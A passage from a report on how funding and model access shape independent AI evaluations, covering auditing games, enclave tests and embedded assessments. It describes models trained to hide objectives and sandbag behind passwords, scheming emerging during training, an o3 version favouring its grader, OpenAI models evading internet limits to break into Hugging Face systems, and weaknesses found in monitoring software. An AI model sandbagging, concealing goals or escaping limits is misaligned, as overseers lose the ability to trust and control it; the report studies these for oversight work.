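None of this shows that Epoch's results favored OpenAI. The money also paid for a large set of original problems, a project Epoch had asked several funders to support. Epoch AI lists a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data among its projects with OpenAI. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. A developer's money can improve a test while making it harder for outsiders to check.

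Epoch now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access, and asks before each project whether it will have full editorial independence. It also gets most of its money from grants and donations, so its survival depends less on any one client.

Free credits like those METR uses can distort results even if the evaluator feels no pressure. If one developer provides unlimited tokens and another provides none, an evaluator might give the first developer's model 50 million tokens per attempt and the second's only 2 million. In AISI's example from the computing section, that difference could raise the same model's success rate from 5% to 30%, so the model from the developer that gave nothing would look safer. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models on equal budgets, but those budgets are then limited to what they can afford for the least generous developer's model.

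Credits are also less flexible than cash. An evaluator can't use them to pay a chemist or run a competitor's model. They suit tests that need many automated runs better than tests that need careful human work.

Philanthropic donors can fund work that no client would order, such as a public benchmark or a study that might embarrass the whole industry, but they still influence which questions get attention. METR plans to use its recent funding to study subjects such as autonomous capabilities and AI systems that improve themselves. A donor more worried about housing discrimination would presumably fund different tests.

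Charities can have financial interests in AI too. Epoch's diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks. One evaluation is unlikely to move those stocks much, so the incentive to skew results is probably weak, but readers can judge that only because Epoch discloses the investments.

Public money reduces dependence on developers but can bring its own restrictions. Epoch prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. A long government contract can provide the steady funding that human baselines need. But the agency usually decides what the contract covers, and a new government may have different priorities.

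The evidence is thinnest for investor funding, and no known study compares the findings of investor-backed evaluators with those of charities. Investors expect a return, so an evaluator they own has reason to favor work it can sell repeatedly, such as monitoring software or product rankings. Sales could free the evaluator from relying on donors, but if its main customers are AI developers, it would again depend on the companies it tests.

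### Control over resources in twelve African projects

An evaluator can choose its own questions and still depend on someone else to run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions between late 2022 and 2025. Three researchers independently classified each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not measure how often their initial classifications agreed.

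They distinguished control over design (who chose the tasks and scoring) from control over infrastructure (who controlled the computing, data, funding and access to models). They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. They generally counted providers' credits as partial control. They found three patterns.

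| Pattern | Projects | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | 5 | African teams | Outsiders, or none used | Partial in three, limited to critique or analysis in two |
| Constrained independence | 3 | African teams | African teams, fully or partly | High in two, partial in one |

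Projects that controlled only the design of their tests never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. A team that needs someone else's computers to run a test can't score highly, even if it is free to write its own questions. The finding also rests on just three projects that ran models and two that only reviewed existing work.

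The study can't show that grants protect independence better than credits do, because its coding rule assumes this. The rule also doesn't obviously explain every classification. The researchers classed Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, as having partial control over infrastructure, but they classed three other projects that used credits as having none. Lelapa was also testing a language model it had built itself, so its evaluation was not independent of the developer.

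Even so, the individual cases show how funding affects the work. All twelve projects relied on resources that would run out. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, combined credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. Applying takes staff time, and once the credits expire, the team may be unable to repeat the tests on new models.

Hardware wasn't always the barrier. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of fetuses, but a team led from Barcelona designed the evaluation and did the analysis, using a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues attribute this division of work to differences in expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Donated processors would not have fixed those differences. By contrast, the South African team behind SAfriSenti achieved a high degree of independence with university hardware,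 some rented computing and no outside funding, but it relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited how much it could do.

Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed one exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three. Canada is rich, so national poverty can't fully explain the pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

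In the third exercise, Kenya wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but the leaders ran and scored them. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the public record shows no clear right for them to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. Control over resources could plausibly affect technical quality in this way, as well as independence. The study did not test whether giving Kenya that control would have improved the scoring. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

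### Whether refusing payment makes evaluators independent

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators such as METR and Apollo are not independent of the companies they test. The companies decide who gets access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. The essay also says donors and taxpayers pay for tests that developers receive free. It reports that insiders said they would lose access if they publicly criticized a company. The insiders are anonymous, so readers can't check how many there were or where they worked.

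METR usually answers concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that it takes no payment from AI companies. In what appears to be an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes said that METR was open to donations from these companies' employees if the donations did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR's current policy rules out all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

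Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer, but it did not leave METR free to publish its early findings. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to share what it found with anyone outside the companies. In the earlier model, refusing payment took the fees out of $V$, but $V$ still included access to the AI models.

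The terms have since improved, and the companies in METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it. But METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project. It let companies withdraw without public announcement until they approved the use of their private information. It tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

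Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if the same rule applies to flattering claims. Silent withdrawal is a more serious problem, because if companies with worrying results are more likely to withdraw, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence is accurate. METR stands by its conclusions and has disclosed these choices, so readers can take them into account. The disclosure is also the strongest evidence for the essay's charge, because METR had little to gain from it.

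Another reply is that some groups don't need the companies much. Buck Shlegeris says Redwood Research would regret losing its official relationships with developers but could survive without them. Surviving without them is easier for a group that can do useful work on public models and documents than for one whose purpose is to test models before release. A group that refuses to depend on developers may therefore have to give up studying some of the most important questions.

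The essay's complaint about free testing also leads to a dilemma. When evaluators charge nothing, donors subsidize some of the world's richest companies, but evaluators who charge developers directly may fear losing them as clients. Epoch charges, and aims for prices at least as high as those of industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its partners. A third option is to make developers pay without letting them choose who gets the money.

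### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a voluntary fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require contributions and a separately governed administrator to assign and pay the evaluators. The table compares both plans with the Gujarat experiment.

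| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Funds raised for the study | Voluntary company contributions, possibly with donations | Compulsory company fees |
| Choice of evaluator | Random | By the fund, with rotation | By the administrator, among qualified bidders |
| Price | Flat fee set in advance | Not specified | Bids, compared after a check of quality |
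| Repeat tests | Random 20% | Not specified | When risks or evidence call for them |
| Reward for good work | Accuracy bonus in year two | Not specified | Better chance of future assignments |

Even the smaller contributions would matter in a field this size. Two companies paying $10 million each would provide more than the roughly $15 million METR estimated its three main lines of work could use in 2026. Pooling the money would also make an evaluator's income depend less on any one report.

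But a company could still punish the fund by leaving it. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a damaging report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. The administrator might then choose evaluators who were unlikely to upset the remaining companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money, though an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

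Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows the value and limits of voluntary funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take that money back if it dislikes one of the board's rulings. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

A compulsory fee avoids this problem and has precedents. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the US government's review of their products, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators would get the same pay whether their findings were good or bad, with no bonus for finding more failures. Ruling out bonuses is sensible because paying per failure would encourage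 evaluators to report trivial ones.

Gujarat's experience suggests some changes to both plans. Rotation alone is a weak safeguard, since false reports were common there even though the state's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Competitive bidding is also risky, because price competition in Gujarat pushed fees below the cost of doing the work. Kalkar and colleagues would check the quality of each bid before comparing prices, which should help, but a fixed fee based on the staff and computing needed would be safer.

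Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same standard measurements. Only a few groups may be able to test a frontier model for biological risks, and they may use different methods. A fund could choose at random among the qualified groups, but with only two, the developer will have a good idea of whom to expect. A single fund would also have great power over its evaluators. If its staff cared only about catastrophic risks, or only about everyday ones, a group with other interests might have no other source of funding.

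Central payment wouldn't guarantee access either. Gujarat could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, yet around 30% of the factories in the study submitted none in a given year. Some said the rules didn't apply to them. A voluntary fund would have no such penalties, and a compulsory one would need a law that covers access as well as fees.

Re-checks may be the most important feature to copy. Kalkar and colleagues would set money aside for repeat tests but release it only when specific risks or evidence called for them, so a reassuring report might never trigger one. Repeating a random fifth of evaluations in full would expose reassuring reports to checks too, but would add roughly a fifth to the testing budget. It would cost much less to have a second team re-read a random sample of transcripts. This could catch refusals that the first team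 had counted as failures, but it would not show what the model could have done with better elicitation.

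## How access to proprietary models limits what outsiders can find

Even a well-funded evaluator with no ties to the developer depends on it for access to the model. The developer decides which version of the model outsiders can use, how much of its inner workings they can see, and what they learn about its training. Deeper access can settle questions that can't be answered by conversing with the model. But in the largest experiment on the subject, the biggest gains came from using fairly shallow access well.

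### What each level of access permits

The table draws mainly on two papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches evaluation techniques to the access they require. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what evaluators need and developers' reasons for withholding it.

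| What the developer provides | What evaluators can do with it | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Run test questions, write attacks by hand | Does the public product give dangerous advice? |
| A version without safeguards | Measure ability without refusals | What could a criminal do after getting around the refusals? |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps before an answer | Did the model mention that it suspected a test? |
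| Token probabilities | Score some tests more precisely, guide automated attacks | How close was the model to giving a different answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples | Does it have an ability that it doesn't show? |
| Weights and internal activity | Compute attacks, study how the model represents ideas | Does it keep track of a user's politics? |
| Training data and documents | Look for leaked test questions, trace problems to their source | Had the model already seen this test? |

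An outsider can have the kind of access described in one row without having the kind described in another. A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model through an online service without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Someone who downloads an open model has the weights but may know nothing about the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it.

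With access to a version without safeguards, the nonprofit in the hacking example would have avoided the model's refusals. Also testing the public version would have shown how much protection the safeguards add.

Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions. If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to cheat, that is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

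The benefit of token probabilities is easier to calculate. On a multiple-choice question that the model answers immediately, an evaluator can read off the probability of the correct answer instead of estimating it from repeated attempts. This removes the $\sigma^2$ term from Miller's formula in the computing section. In the example there, the variance of the score falls from

$$\frac{1/12+1/6}{n}=\frac{1}{4n}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{1}{12n}$$

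so 100 questions become as informative as 300. The trick doesn't carry over to an agent that writes thousands of words before it succeeds or fails. Developers also have a reason to hide these probabilities, because attackers can use them to work out details of a model's design.

What a result shows about a model can depend on the model's training data. Researchers presented GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, as a sign of its intelligence. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people have posted collections of TikZ animals online. If the training data included many of them, the unicorn is less impressive, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

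### The case against black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Suppose someone had secretly trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contained a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{20}$ such sequences. An evaluator who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

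An evaluator who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output, and use them to look for inputs that make the model fail. This works very well on images. It is harder with text, because a word can't change by a small amount, so researchers use approximations or alter the model's internal activity directly. None of these methods is certain to find the five words, but they guide the search with information about the model.

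A model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an evaluator can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With internal access, the evaluator could also test whether a classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than conversations alone provide, but it isn't proof, because the classifier might be a poor one.

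Fine-tuning matters because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. Several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model this way learns what it could do if someone stole or retrained it.

The paper reviews research on individual techniques rather than comparing complete audits done with different levels of access. Some of its contributors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. The paper also contains evidence that deeper access isn't always necessary. Prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, and researchers found some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones, which requires no special access.

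Ordinary access is enough for many purposes. If a public chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the transcript is sufficient evidence that it does, and access to the weights could at most help explain why. Ordinary access can also answer many questions about a product as people use it, such as whether it gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents can't provide, works on any kind of model, and creates fewer risks for the developer than deeper access does.

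Evaluators struggle to show that a model is safe in general. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Deeper access helps but doesn't solve the problem.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Researchers have used these games to test methods, but no known study has used them to compare evaluation organizations.

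In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

The score shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show what access contributed. Suppose that only one team had restricted access, and that it was the team that failed. If access made no difference, the single failure would still have fallen on that team one time in four. The teams also consisted of different people, so a gap between them could reflect skill or luck. To detect even a huge effect, such as a success rate of 75% with deep access and 25% without, the sample-size rule from the computing section gives

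$$n=\frac{4}{0.5^2}=16$$

teams in each group, with access assigned at random. Few organizations could recruit 32 qualified teams, and no team can play twice, because it knows the answer after the first game.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) avoided one of these problems by giving the same auditors more access partway through. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make those three look suspicious. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, had to identify the sandbagging models. According to the AI Security Institute, both teams came from its own staff.

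In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, or about a week for four people. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model, and it classified two of the five correctly.

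Both scores are below the 2.5 that someone flipping a coin would average, though a coin-flipper would get one or none right 19% of the time. The score improved by one model, and the team had also had more time by then, so the change is poor evidence that access helps. The two scores also don't compare an ordinary account with access to the weights, because the blue team could see internal activity from the start.

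Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Improvement after this training was a poor sign of sandbagging, because some models that weren't sandbagging improved too. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can still train it on an example and use the higher score. The developer could offer this through a fine-tuning service without handing over the weights.

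Training on examples from other tests did not work, so the evaluator needs correct answers for the same kind of task, and these may be hard to write if the task is dangerous. The tests also had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own.

### What AuditBench found about internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play as often as researchers like. They gave copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They instilled each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, for a total of 56 models.

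The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or nearly 900 runs per set. The table shows the overall results for some of the sets.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
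|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. In user sampling, the model writes what a user might say next. In text completion, it continues raw text outside the chat format. All three can bring out things the model has learned not to reveal when it answers as an assistant.

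The five tools that relied on internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Among these models, those that learned their behavior from example conversations were the hardest to investigate, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points. On those that learned their behavior from documents, text completion with a second model still succeeded 82.6% of the time.

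Internal tools helped in some cases. In one version of the model trained to be skeptical of specific AI regulations, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can interpret. The features pointed to AI governance, which the agent then investigated. But with two of the black-box tools that use a second model, the agent found the same behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

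Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without the agent reaching the right conclusion. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate problems that weren't there. When the autoencoder picked up features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

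These results don't show that an ordinary account is all an evaluator needs. The best tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but a normal chat window doesn't offer them, so the developer would have to allow them. An experienced interpretability researcher might have understood the puzzle clue that Haiku didn't understand, and a longer investigation might have made better use of noisy evidence. The researchers also planted every behavior through narrow training on one base model, and problems that arise by themselves in a frontier model may leave different traces.

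### Why access and skill need each other

AuditBench also shows the value of skill when access stays the same. The agent had text completion in both conditions, but its success rate rose by about 23 points when a second model generated good inputs for it. In the sandbagging game, the blue team spent a week on prompts and probes and still missed a model that it later caught by training on a single example. An evaluation can fall short if evaluators lack either the right access or the skill to interpret what they see.

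Outsiders who get a model's weights also need hardware to run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, but one NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Evaluators need even more memory to train the model or study its internal activity. Fine-tuning is difficult to set up. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months testing the code and settings, so an outsider who gets these along with the model can save a lot of time.

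A small nonprofit might therefore gain more from a hosted fine-tuning service, good documentation and a version of the model without safeguards than from a copy of the weights. Weights are more useful to a group that already employs interpretability researchers.

The AEF-1 standard combines access with other conditions. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The standard also includes transparency about methods.

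An evaluation can thus meet AEF-1's minimum with black-box access alone. That minimum is reasonable for work that looks for failures, but the sandbagging game suggests it's too low for a claim that a model has no hidden abilities. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that link the confidence of a conclusion to the access behind it. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. No known study has tested whether evaluations that meet AEF-1's conditions, or those of the assurance levels, reach more accurate conclusions.

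### The two-sided privacy problem

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its next model's training data. Questions about hacking or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

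Bucknall and colleagues define the problem using sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires, and let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\varnothing$$

The weights clearly belong to the first overlap. Test questions can fall into the second even if the developer has no interest in them, because it may want to check that evaluators are staying within agreed limits and protecting its secrets. It can hardly monitor their work without seeing their questions.

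Most outside evaluators send their questions through the developer's servers. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but evaluators cannot verify this. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not test it on their fully private set.

An AI developer could give outside evaluators a different version of its model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and controls the system they use. A unique label for each version would help evaluators check that they are testing the one on sale, and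 it need not reveal how the model works.

Evaluators who keep their methods secret from developers may also find less. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information instead, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. A team with months to work can reasonably accept that delay, but it would be a serious problem for a team with a week.

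### A test in a sealed computer

In August 2026, Google and AVERI announced a test designed to keep both sides' secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Both used an enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the company operating it can't read what is inside. As MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* explains, an enclave normally protects one user from the cloud provider, whereas this one had to protect two users from each other. The design works like this:

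1. Google submits the code that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the code for its test.
2. Each side can hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. The hidden parts may use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined checks this.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed record of the software loaded in the enclave. Both sides approve the code and agree who will receive the results.
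4. Only then do the encrypted weights and questions enter the enclave, where the model answers the questions.
5. The evaluator alone decrypts and grades the answers.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind staff say the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2.

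The test didn't fully carry out step 2 of its design. Some of Google's code was too hard to rebuild from approved parts, so AVERI agreed to run code that it couldn't fully inspect. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation, and outsiders can't reproduce the operating system that runs in the enclave. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust Google on these points. The test also used a small model that fit on a single processor, and testing the largest models would require many enclaves working together.

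The project's technical report estimates, based on NVIDIA's measurements, that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. It attributes most of the cost to legal agreements and code review. A small evaluator would struggle to pay these fixed costs for a single test, but standard contracts and reusable code could reduce them.

The enclave protected AVERI's questions, but AVERI still saw only the model's outputs, as it would have with an ordinary account. In principle, evaluators could get deeper access by using the same method to run approved white-box tools on weights they never see. Google and AVERI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether keeping the questions secret changed the result. A simple way to find out would be to run the public and unpublished questions on the same model and report the gap in scores.

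A trusted intermediary is another solution. In July 2026, NIST opened a program in which some participants submit models, others submit test data, and NIST runs the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the program will start with models that handle images and text, on subjects such as genomics and public safety. This approach needs less new technology than an enclave, but both sides have to trust NIST. The agency's AI center is also studying technical solutions under a research agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

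### Access to the training process

Even a perfectly sealed test covers only the version of the model that the developer loads. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outsiders to have access to versions of the model saved during training, the training data, the model's behavior during training, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. These records matter because a developer that repeatedly trains away suspicious reasoning may teach the model to hide it, even if each correction seems sensible.

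Apollo has tried the first kind with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version put the wishes of the grader, which scores the model's answers, ahead of the developer's 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Such tendencies can therefore change a great deal during training. But because the later version behaved worse, the result doesn't show that they vanish before release, which is the stronger part of Apollo's argument.

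Such reviews could run alongside training without delaying a release. But they would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo also stands to benefit from the idea, since it hopes to carry out the reviews.

### Researchers without an invitation

Many outsiders have no agreement with a developer. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. These risks can affect the technical quality of evaluations as well as fairness. To find out what a criminal could get from a chatbot, a researcher must try to get around its refusals, which may break the terms of use. A researcher who fears losing access may stop after a few mild attempts and report that the safeguards held.

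One remedy is a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish researchers who act in good faith within set limits. Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to adopt targeted safe harbors. Researchers would have to follow established practices to qualify, and victims should still be able to hold someone liable if a test causes harm.

Such limits can bring back the privacy problem. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer may want proof during the test that researchers are staying within the limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what they type. A developer's promise also covers only its own decisions about accounts and lawsuits. It would not have reassured the journalist in the 2021 survey who feared prosecution under a computer crime law, because only legislators or the courts can remove that risk.

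## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. The first took place in March 2026, so the evidence on how this access affects the quality of evaluations comes from a handful of cases, and most accounts of them come from the evaluators and companies involved. No known study has compared an embedded team's answer with a remote team's answer to the same question.

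Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its own models, which outsiders can hardly judge. A remote tester can find out whether an AI agent will delete files without permission. An evaluator inside the company can also find out whether the company's monitoring would catch the deletion, whether anyone reads the alerts, and how many files the agent could reach. Embedded evaluators can also ask the engineer responsible about a surprising result, while a remote team might have to negotiate for more data.

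### Short visits in 2026

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around limits on their internet access and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

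Although the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, they lacked the infrastructure data and access to the model. The missing data made it harder to check what the models had done on OpenAI's systems. Without access to the model, the investigators also could not test an explanation of its behavior in the obvious way, by changing one detail of the situation and seeing whether the model behaved differently.

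METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts, and their OpenAI devices never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

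One or two people can show in three weeks that a monitoring system has weaknesses, but it is harder to show how many remain. Two evaluators who searched separately could make a rough estimate from the overlap in their findings. If one found six flaws, the other found five, and three were the same, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{6\times 5}{3}=10$$

They would have found eight of the ten. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both people will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. An evaluator working alone cannot make even this estimate.

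### The terms of the longer arrangements

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16.

| Evaluator and host | People and length | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
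| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Redaction of confidential information, and restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | Misbehavior in one large training run; a broader review of monitoring is still under discussion | Redaction of confidential information |
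| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | As for METR at OpenAI, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.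 Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when they matter enough.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may publicly describe the redaction and say whether it was justified, without revealing the content. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could therefore block a SecureBio finding it disliked, so the published findings may not be representative.

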